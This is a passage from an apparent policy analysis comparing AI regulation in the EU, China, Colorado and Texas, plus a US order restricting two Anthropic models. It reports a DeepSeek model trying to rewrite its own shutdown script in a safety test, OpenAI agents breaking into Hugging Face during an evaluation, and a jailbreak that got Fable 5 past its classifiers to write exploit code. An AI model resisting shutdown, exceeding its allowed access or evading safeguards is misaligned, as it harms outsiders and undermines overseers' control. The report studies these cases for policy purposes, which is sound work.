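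Staffing also limits enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Such checks matter particularly for the thresholds, because a developer estimates its own compute total, which determines whether it has systemic-risk duties and sets the threshold for everyone who modifies the model.

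National authorities enforce most of the rules for systems and deployers, and they are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the listed areas, such as education, now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The Omnibus also eased the requirements for some businesses and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that it expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers. For more than a year, the Commission can therefore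 fine the company that trained a model, while a college that uses the model to rank applicants has no high-risk duties.

### AI agents and the Act's roles

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions with little supervision, often using software tools. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes products have clear boundaries, risks are fairly stable and each company has a separate role, and that agents fit all three assumptions poorly.

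In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but the same system did well with one group of people and badly with another, which shows why it is difficult to vouch for an agent in advance.

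The Act's accuracy requirement poorly suits this kind of failure. A regulator can measure how often an image classifier is right, but an agent may face choices where no single decision is plainly correct. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that distributes limited housing assistance and must weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They think robustness, the ability to cope with errors and unexpected conditions, is closer to what matters, though developers find it hard to achieve in agents.

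Responsibility is also harder to divide, because no model provider can foresee every combination of tools and settings in which customers will use its model. Some risks are still best handled once, by the model provider. If a model tends to reproduce private information from its training data, for example, correcting the model is more reliable than asking every builder of agents to filter its output. This seems a strong reason to keep separate duties for model providers, even for readers who share the paper's doubts about regulating AI product by product.

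The one-third rule also misses changes made by building an agent around a model. A builder might connect a model to a web browser, a payment account and a tool for running code, and give it standing instructions to work for days without supervision. This could change what the model can do more than most fine-tuning would. But the builder uses no training compute, so it can never become a model provider under this indicative test. It is a system provider, and unless the agent counts as high-risk, its duties are little more than telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

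The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring model providers to test how their models behave with tools and as part of larger systems. A provider can test common arrangements before release, but it learns about unusual ones only if someone tells it. The AI Office's reporting channel lets downstream companies complain that a model provider has broken the rules. If a company's agent fails in a way that nobody predicted, there may be no breach to report, even though the model provider and every other company building on the same model would benefit from hearing about the failure.

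## China's generative AI rules: duties on services offered to the public

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, apply to one kind of deployment, a service offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The Measures have no threshold for compute, revenue or tested capability, so they apply to a two-person company with a small chatbot as much as to Alibaba, but not to a developer that never offers its model to the public.

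### Who counts as a provider

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translated in AGORA) covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. Article 22 defines these companies and people as providers, including those who offer the service through "programmable interfaces". A developer that sells API access can therefore be a provider even when another company's name is on the app.

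The company that builds the app also fits the definition, because it uses the technology to serve the public. The Measures do not specify how the two should divide their duties. They also leave unclear whether a developer that sells API access only to businesses is serving "the public".

The Measures do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files for its own staff has no duties under them, though data protection law still applies. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, likewise stresses that the Measures apply only to services for the domestic public. The exclusion fits Article 9, which makes a provider responsible as a producer of online content, because a model that only the bank's staff can use puts nothing online. It also fits the aim in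 Article 3 of "equal emphasis on development and security", since regulating laboratories before they had a product would have slowed development.

### Filing and registration

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase.

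According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from the compliance vendor AppInChina, a company must file its service if it developed the model, fine-tuned it or runs it independently. An application that directly calls an already filed model needs only a simpler registration with the CAC's local offices.

| Company | What it does | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Offers a chatbot based on its own model | Filing |
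| Start-up | Fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to the public | Filing |
| Host | Runs an unchanged open-weight model as a public service | Filing |
| Application builder | Calls a filed model through an API | Registration |
| Bank | Uses a model only for its own staff | Neither |

China's rules cover hosts and small modifiers much more clearly than the American and European rules do. The start-up that spent $10,000 on fine-tuning had an uncertain status under the FRONTIER Act and was far below the EU's one-third threshold. In China, it would have to file before offering its model as a public chatbot, however little compute it had used.

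By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and AppInChina.

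| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are growing faster than filings. In September and October 2026 the authorities added 224 registrations and 133 filings, so most of the new services were built on a model already on file. The totals count services rather than companies or models, and they don't show how many services operate without a filing or registration.

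A filing applies to a particular service, and even to the particular devices it runs on. According to a headline published alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had also completed filing for use on tablets and laptops.

Older rules require a generative AI product to have an algorithm filing in addition to its generative AI filing, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe as a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Under the rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, both the company that offers a synthetic media service and the company that supplies its technology must file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

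The CAC also requires every generative AI application already online to display the name and filing or launch number of the filed or registered model it uses. This lets the regulator trace more of the supply chain than most of the companies in it can. If a parent complains about a homework app, for example, the regulator can find the app's operator from the registration, the model from the notice on the product page, and the company behind the model from the model's filing.

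This system identifies the companies but not the cause of a failure. In the AlienChat case, a model name and filing number would have led the Shanghai authorities to the supplier of the chatbot's model, but the authorities would still have had to work out which company's changes produced the obscene material. The notice also does not have to name a reseller between the app and the model.

### What a provider must do

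Many of the Measures' duties concern content. Article 4 bans output that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. It also requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and to take steps against discrimination when they choose training data and when they run the service.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn the user, limit or close the account, and keep records.

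Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. They must also try to make the data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 requires providers to set clear rules for the people who label training data by hand and to spot-check their work. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its data came from and how its algorithms work.

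Providers must have a service agreement with their users, protect what users type in, and offer an easy way to complain, with published time limits for a response. They must also try to keep children from becoming addicted to the service. For violations that other laws do not cover, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

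An application builder that rents a model can meet some of these duties, such as blocking an answer, closing an account and handling complaints, but it cannot retrain the developer's model or explain how the developer selected the training data. The two routes reduce this problem, because the model behind a registered application has its own filing and the regulator can put those questions to the developer. Still, the Measures do not require the developer to help the builder.

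### Labels, platforms and app stores

Article 12 requires providers to label generated images and video. Since September 2025, the separate Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have specified how to do this and extended duties to companies that don't generate content themselves. A provider must add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Content platforms must check the metadata and mark a post as AI-generated if they find the hidden label. If they don't find one, they must mark the post as possibly AI-generated when the user says it is, or as suspected AI-generated when they detect other traces of AI. Before listing an app, an app store must ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling materials.

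Compliance seems patchy. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, lists a February crackdown on false information spread without AI labels. According to GMT8 Press, the CAC opened a channel in June for public complaints about AI applications, and poor labelling is one of its 14 categories.

In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services, which date from 2000 (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). Under Article 27, an app store that knows a user is spreading banned content would have to stop transmitting it, remove it and report it. Article 30 would forbid anyone from knowingly supplying technology, tools or services to a person who breaks the content rules. This could make a model supplier liable if it kept serving an app that it knew was producing banned material. It would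 also give suppliers a reason not to check, because a supplier that never checked would be safer from liability.

The draft would also require every internet information service to get approval from the telecommunications authorities. Wang Limei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that approval at entry ensures a provider has basic security in place and deals with problems at their source. Her argument is reasonable for services that must apply before they open, but regulators cannot foresee at that stage how an AI service will behave after the provider updates the model or users find new ways to misuse it.

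### Weights released for download

The Measures do not specify whether publishing a model's weights counts as providing a service. It probably does not, because a downloaded file generates nothing until somebody runs it. The duties are also written for a provider that has users, can close their accounts and can stop the model from generating. A developer has no such control over a copy running on someone else's computer. The Measures therefore cover the developer's own chatbot and any public service in China that another company runs with the weights, but probably not the upload or private use of a downloaded copy.

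The safeguards a provider adds to its hosted service do not come with the model's downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% without them. The test covered one behaviour of one model, so it provides little evidence about other risks. But it suggests that approval of a hosted service is a poor guide to the safety of the same model once downloaded.

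DeepSeek now makes the same distinction in a policy it published on 3 December 2026, which requires one approval for a model's hosted service and another for its release as open weights. Before releasing weights, the company will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. The Interim Measures do not require this second approval, so DeepSeek could presumably drop it.

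Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, calls China's rules for domestically hosted services unusually well developed but says Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control for open weights. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using downloaded models, because the authorities closely monitor the Chinese internet, the models have some political restraint trained into their weights, and the most capable ones can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a crackdown. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that some analysts thought a rule change might be imminent.

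### Services that cross the border

Article 2 covers foreign companies that serve the mainland public. If a foreign company's service breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to notify other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service. If blocking works, it protects users in China, but the foreign developer does not have to repair the model.

The Measures do not apply to a Chinese company that serves only customers abroad, and proposed export controls would leave much of this business unrestricted. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, as Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as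 an export, but selling access to it through an API, app or website would not.

A Chinese developer's API for customers in Brazil would fall outside the Interim Measures, because the customers are not in mainland China, and outside the export controls, because the weights stay there. If the service failed, the customers would have to rely on Brazilian law.

The draft is lenient on open weights, excluding technology that is already public and offering nearly automatic licences for releasing restricted technology as open source. But Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. An opinion column, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is making clear it can stop the outflow of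 open models, though it is not doing so. The licensing plan supports this view, since the ministry could later make an automatic licence slow or hard to get. Exporters already have to register some transfers while they wait for the final rules, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Dangerous use that never reaches the public

The exclusion for research and internal use is harder to defend when a model can do damage before anyone offers it to the public. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the Measures would not treat the laboratory as a provider. Other laws might punish the intrusion, but the Measures would not require the laboratory to test the model, secure the experiment or report what happened. The FRONTIER Act would at least require large developers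 to report regularly on the risks of internal use.

The Chinese government regards some of these abilities as dangerous. The October draft would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. The commerce ministry warned that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure. But export controls do not stop a company from building such a system in China and using it there.

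Xie and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that China's AI regulation had largely taken shape. This is a fair description of the rules for public services, which now cover chatbots that imitate human relationships. The July draft has a section on AI services that would strengthen the response to the more serious AI safety risks, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), but it too concerns AI used to provide internet information services. For the most dangerous capabilities, DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines drawn up by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the Interim Measures do not require any developer to observe them.

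## Colorado and Texas: duties on organisations that use AI in decisions

A Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 would cover a bank whose managers used a language model to choose whom to hire, even if the bank used the model only for its own staff and so fell outside China's Interim Measures. Laws like Colorado's apply when AI affects a decision about a person, however much computing power went into the model. Colorado passed the first broad law of this kind in the United States, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. Texas considered a similar measure, House Bill 1709, in its 2025 session, but the bill failed.

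### Colorado's law and its replacement

SB 24-205 regulated "high-risk" AI systems. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes these as systems used in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and lending. Both developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using an AI system.

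A deployer also needed a risk-management programme and a yearly impact assessment, a written review of what the system does and whom it might harm. A developer had to give its deployers information about the system. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that met this and certain other duties would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

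Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations". He warned of complicated compliance and a patchwork of state laws, and convened a working group to revise the bill (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189.

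Colorado's new law concerns "automated decision-making technology". Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* defines this as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Duties begin when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the law drops the earlier act's general duty of care and yearly assessments, but retains duties to disclose information and keep records.

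After an unfavourable decision, a deployer must explain it, tell the person how to find out what data the system used, and offer a human review on request. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to BillTrack50 (2026), companies first get 60 days' notice to fix a problem.

The new law is narrower overall, but Consumer Finance Monitor notes that it removed conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies. However, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists new accommodations for insurers, creditors and health-care organisations, so many of these companies may have lighter duties instead of an exemption.

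It is unclear when Colorado will be able to enforce SB 26-189. LawFuel reported in June that the halt on enforcement also covers this law, and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a longer injunction. xAI can make that request up to 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules, which the attorney general's office was still revising in October, when it published an interim draft. Companies could therefore have duties from January that the state cannot yet enforce, though in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated 1 January as the start of compliance.

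The attorney general's office has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules in the same round of comments.

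### The Texas bill

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, HB 1709 as filed, has much in common with Colorado's first law. The bill would have required a developer to give each deployer a written report on how to use the system, its known limitations, its performance and the type of data behind it. It would also have required the deployer to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a major modification.

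Unlike Colorado's law, the Texas bill also placed duties on distributors, meaning anyone other than the developer who makes an AI system available commercially. A reseller with reason to know that a high-risk system broke the rules would have had to withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the developer. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable duty for resellers. The Texas bill's fines, usually $50,000 to $100,000 for each violation left uncorrected after 30 days' notice, would have applied only to developers and deployers. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a reseller to comply, but could not have fined it under those provisions.

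The Texas bill also defined high-risk systems more narrowly. In both states, a system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as an AI-generated factor that assists in the decision and could change the outcome. In Texas, the factor also had to be "weighed more heavily than any other factor". If an employer gave an AI score a weight of 30%, an interview 40% and references 30%, the score would meet Colorado's definition but not the Texas one.

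HB 1709 died on 2 June 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2024). Texas enacted a different bill, HB 149, later that month. The resulting statute, Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a deployer as a person who deploys an AI system for use in the state.

### An employer buys a screening tool

Suppose a hotel chain receives 1,000 applications for front-desk jobs. It buys screening software from a vendor, which rents a general-purpose model through an API and instructs the model to score each application from 0 to 100. The chain rejects everyone who scores below 60 without a person reading their application.

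The chain is the deployer. These laws would most naturally treat the vendor as the developer, although it did not train a model, because it turned a general-purpose model into a hiring tool. Under an explicit rule in HB 1709, a distributor or deployer becomes a developer if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The company that trained the model probably has no duties under the Texas bill, since it did not build a high-risk system.

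| Task | SB 24-205 | HB 1709 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of discrimination | Hotel chain, every year | Both before use, then the hotel chain every year | Nobody |
| Supply information about the tool | Vendor | Vendor, unless it is a small business | Vendor |
| Tell applicants about the AI | Hotel chain | Possibly nobody | Hotel chain |
| Keep records | Hotel chain, of its assessments | Hotel chain, of its assessments; vendor, of training data | Both |

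The hotel chain can calculate the rates at which the tool passes men and women from its own records, without any access to the model, if it knows the applicants' sex. Suppose 600 of the applicants are men and 400 are women, and the tool passes 240 men and 100 women. That is 40% of the men but only 25% of the women.

The chain cannot easily find the cause. The model may have learned a bias in training, the vendor's instructions may favour careers without breaks, or the chain itself may have asked for experience that fewer of the women had. The vendor can test its instructions by running the same applications again with small changes, but only the company that trained the model can examine the training data. With only 20 applicants, a small employer could easily see a gap like this by chance. The vendor could pool results from all its customers if they agreed to share them.

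HB 1709 would have required the vendor to summarise the model's training data and explain how the data had been checked for bias. The vendor never had that data, and the bill did not require the company that had it to help. The hotel chain's assessment only had to cover what was "reasonably known by or available to the deployer", so the chain could have complied with a document that left out the most useful information. If the vendor was a small business under federal definitions, the bill did not apply to it, so it would not have had to supply even its own instructions.

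The applicants might have learned nothing either, because HB 1709 required disclosure only for high-risk systems intended to interact with consumers, and a tool that ranks applications in the background does not interact with anyone outside the company. The bill listed employment among its consequential decisions, but its definition of a consumer left out anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context", which, read literally, could exclude job applicants from its protection. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* expressly counts employees and job applicants as consumers.

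Holland & Knight notes that Colorado's new law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving the technology, so the vendor could not make the hotel chain pay for the vendor's own discrimination. However, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. A company that sells a general-purpose model without mentioning recruitment may so escape liability even if the bias came from its training data.

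### The case for regulating use

The harm in this example depends on what the hotel chain does with the scores. If it used the same model to suggest interview questions instead, there would be no biased ranking of applicants. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, therefore proposes classifying deployments by risk and giving the riskier ones heavier duties.

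The essay also argues that rules about models are hard to enforce. As AI-Radar's *Regolamentare l'uso dell'AI, non i modelli sottostanti* summarises it, anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, so licences and limits on open weights burden the companies that obey them while others evade them. This is a strong argument for rules on hiring in particular, because a hotel chain has premises and staff in the state, and the attorney general can enforce the rules against it wherever the model came from.

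The Federal Trade Commission already targets use rather than models when it acts against fake product reviews. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* supports the agency's decision not to pursue the makers of models that can write such reviews. A model asked for help with a review cannot reliably distinguish a real customer from a spammer.

Existing law already covers many harmful uses of AI. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI to a hammer, since the law punishes people who injure someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in light rules for developers. Its argument holds for the hotel chain, which would break the law by discriminating with or without AI. But applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists, which is a good reason to add disclosure and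 record-keeping duties to ordinary discrimination law.

Use-based rules can also account for circumstances that nobody could have tested before release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) asks how a regulator could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was certified. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, which it compares to the regulation of driving and medical practice. The proposal would suit agents, whose behaviour changes with their tools, but someone would still have to collect the results and send them to a company able to fix any faults.

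### Where use-based rules fall short

A deployer's access limits how far it can examine a model beyond its results. Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* explains that some useful tests involve altering the model, for example by removing parts of it, which is difficult or impossible through an API. API providers also charge by the amount of data, which discourages extensive routine testing. The hotel chain can still compare pass rates, so limited access matters less for detecting discrimination in hiring than for detecting rare failures. A hospital, for example, cannot wait until enough patients have been harmed to show that a model gives dangerous advice.

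Rules about use can also cover far more people than rules about models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* agrees that regulating by "use" or "risk" often has a much broader scope, though it may sound friendlier to markets. Colorado's first law, for example, defined a substantial factor to include any AI-generated content used as a basis for a consequential decision. If a manager had asked a chatbot to shorten 30 CVs and hired someone based on the summaries, the chatbot could have counted as a high-risk system.

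The Texas definition would probably have spared that manager, but an employer could easily have evaded it by weighting an AI score just below the interview. It would also have worked badly for tools that filter applicants. The score was the only factor for everyone the hotel chain rejected for scoring below 60, but it might have counted for very little among those it interviewed. So the same tool could have been high-risk in some decisions and not in others.

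Colorado's new wording, "materially influence", is a compromise between these two approaches, but businesses and officials already disagree about what it covers. Crenshaw argues that the draft rules presume material influence more readily than the statute allows. Either way, an employer that uses AI only to summarise CVs needs to know before January whether that counts as material influence.

Some dangers arise before anyone uses a model to make the decisions these laws regulate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when the model had no customers. HB 1709 would have barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties over systems that remained "isolated from customer interaction" before deployment. That exemption could cover a model that attacks outsiders during a test. A hiring law also would not address a laboratory's poor security for its model weights.

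Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar objection to relying on use-based rules for frontier AI, but they do not want company-based regulation to replace all other kinds. They leave aside, for instance, how to regulate AI systems that perform only specific tasks. Their proposal and Colorado's law are therefore compatible, and a state that adopted only one would leave a large class of harms uncovered.

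### How a weak downstream rule can reduce safety

Rules for deployers and application builders may also change what model developers do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

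In their model, a regulator can first set a minimum level of safety for a developer's general-purpose model, for the finished product or for both. The developer then chooses how much to invest in its model's safety and performance. A downstream company improves the model for a particular market, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company chooses the option that earns it the most profit, and if either walks away, both earn nothing.

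A simpler version leaves out performance. Let A be the safety the developer provides and T the safety of the finished product, so the downstream company adds T − A. If the companies share revenue equally and every other coefficient is 1, their profits are:

developer's profit = ½T − A²

downstream company's profit = ½T − (T − A)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. One more unit of safety earns each company half a unit of revenue, so each stops after adding 0.25 units, when the extra cost equals the extra revenue. Without regulation, the finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.50.

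Now suppose the regulator requires a finished product to reach a safety level of 0.38, which the companies already exceed. If the developer provides no safety, the downstream company must supply all 0.38 or leave the market. It complies because it can still make a small profit. The developer earns 0.190, slightly more than the 0.188 it earned before, and the product is less safe. Without the rule, the developer would not do this, because the downstream company would add only 0.25 and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125.

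| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Downstream company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the finished product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the finished product | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer's model and 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

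In this example, a rule for the finished product alone reduces safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer gains nothing by cutting back. Above 0.50, the rule improves safety, but the developer still leaves most of the work to the downstream company. At 0.60, it takes all of that company's profit.

Minimum levels for both companies do much better. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this result through a promise alone. Once the developer had invested 0.50, the downstream company would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, but 0.250 by adding the promised 0.50. The developer would expect this and invest less from the start, unless regulation made the promise credible.

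In the full version with performance, Laufer and colleagues give a condition under which some weak rule for the downstream company alone is certain to reduce safety. For each company, let c_p and c_s be the cost coefficients for performance and safety, and r_p and r_s the revenue that a unit of each brings in. A further coefficient, c_ps, measures how much work on one makes the other more expensive. The condition is:

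c_ps < min(√(c_p × c_s), c_p × r_s/r_p, c_s × r_p/r_s)

If all the other coefficients are 1, c_ps must be below 1, meaning that safety and performance must not interfere with each other so much that a company would rather invest in only one. When this condition holds, both companies invest in safety without regulation, so the developer has some safety investment it could cut.

The minimum must also be weak, at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway. In the model, a minimum for the developer alone never reduces safety, but a minimum for both companies can if it falls mainly on the downstream one. In an example with three downstream markets, the same minimum for all of them made the products less safe in each.

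These results assume that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and that the downstream company can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. In the hiring example, the vendor may be unable to remove a bias it cannot trace. The results also assume that the downstream company never makes the model less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning sometimes does. Finally, they assume that customers pay for safety. If customers paid nothing for it, the companies would not invest in safety without regulation, and a minimum could not make matters worse.

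The proofs cover one developer and one downstream company. If developers competed, the downstream company could switch to a safer model, which might discourage developers from cutting back on safety. Laufer and colleagues leave competition for later work. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer adds that their mathematical model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits, taxes or liability would work best.

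Even so, the mechanism is relevant to Colorado and Texas. Both states' texts gave duties to "developers", but in the hotel example that meant the vendor, and the company that trained the model had few duties or none. In the game's terms, almost all of the regulation fell downstream. The EU, by contrast, already enforces duties on model providers but has postponed most duties for high-risk systems and their deployers. Colorado's new law fits the game less well because it mainly requires disclosure and sets no minimum level of safety. It could still discourage the company that trained the model from testing for bias in hiring, if that company expects vendors to do the testing and isn't liable for a use it never advertised.

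## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: restrictions on named models

Colorado and Texas focused on the organisations that use AI, but the US Commerce Department addressed its order of 12 June 2026 to a single developer, Anthropic. The order barred the company from giving any foreign national access to two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a government licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

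### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Under Sun and colleagues' distinction, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are closer to two systems built on one model than to two models.

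The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), drawing on a copy seen by Bloomberg, describes a licence requirement "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

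On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement, so for a few days some American organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable 5. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were. The department lifted both controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

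### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping US order* (2026) reports that Amazon and the government were in contact about this before the order, and that one source said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part.

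Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When the company later gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had only got into the safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless.

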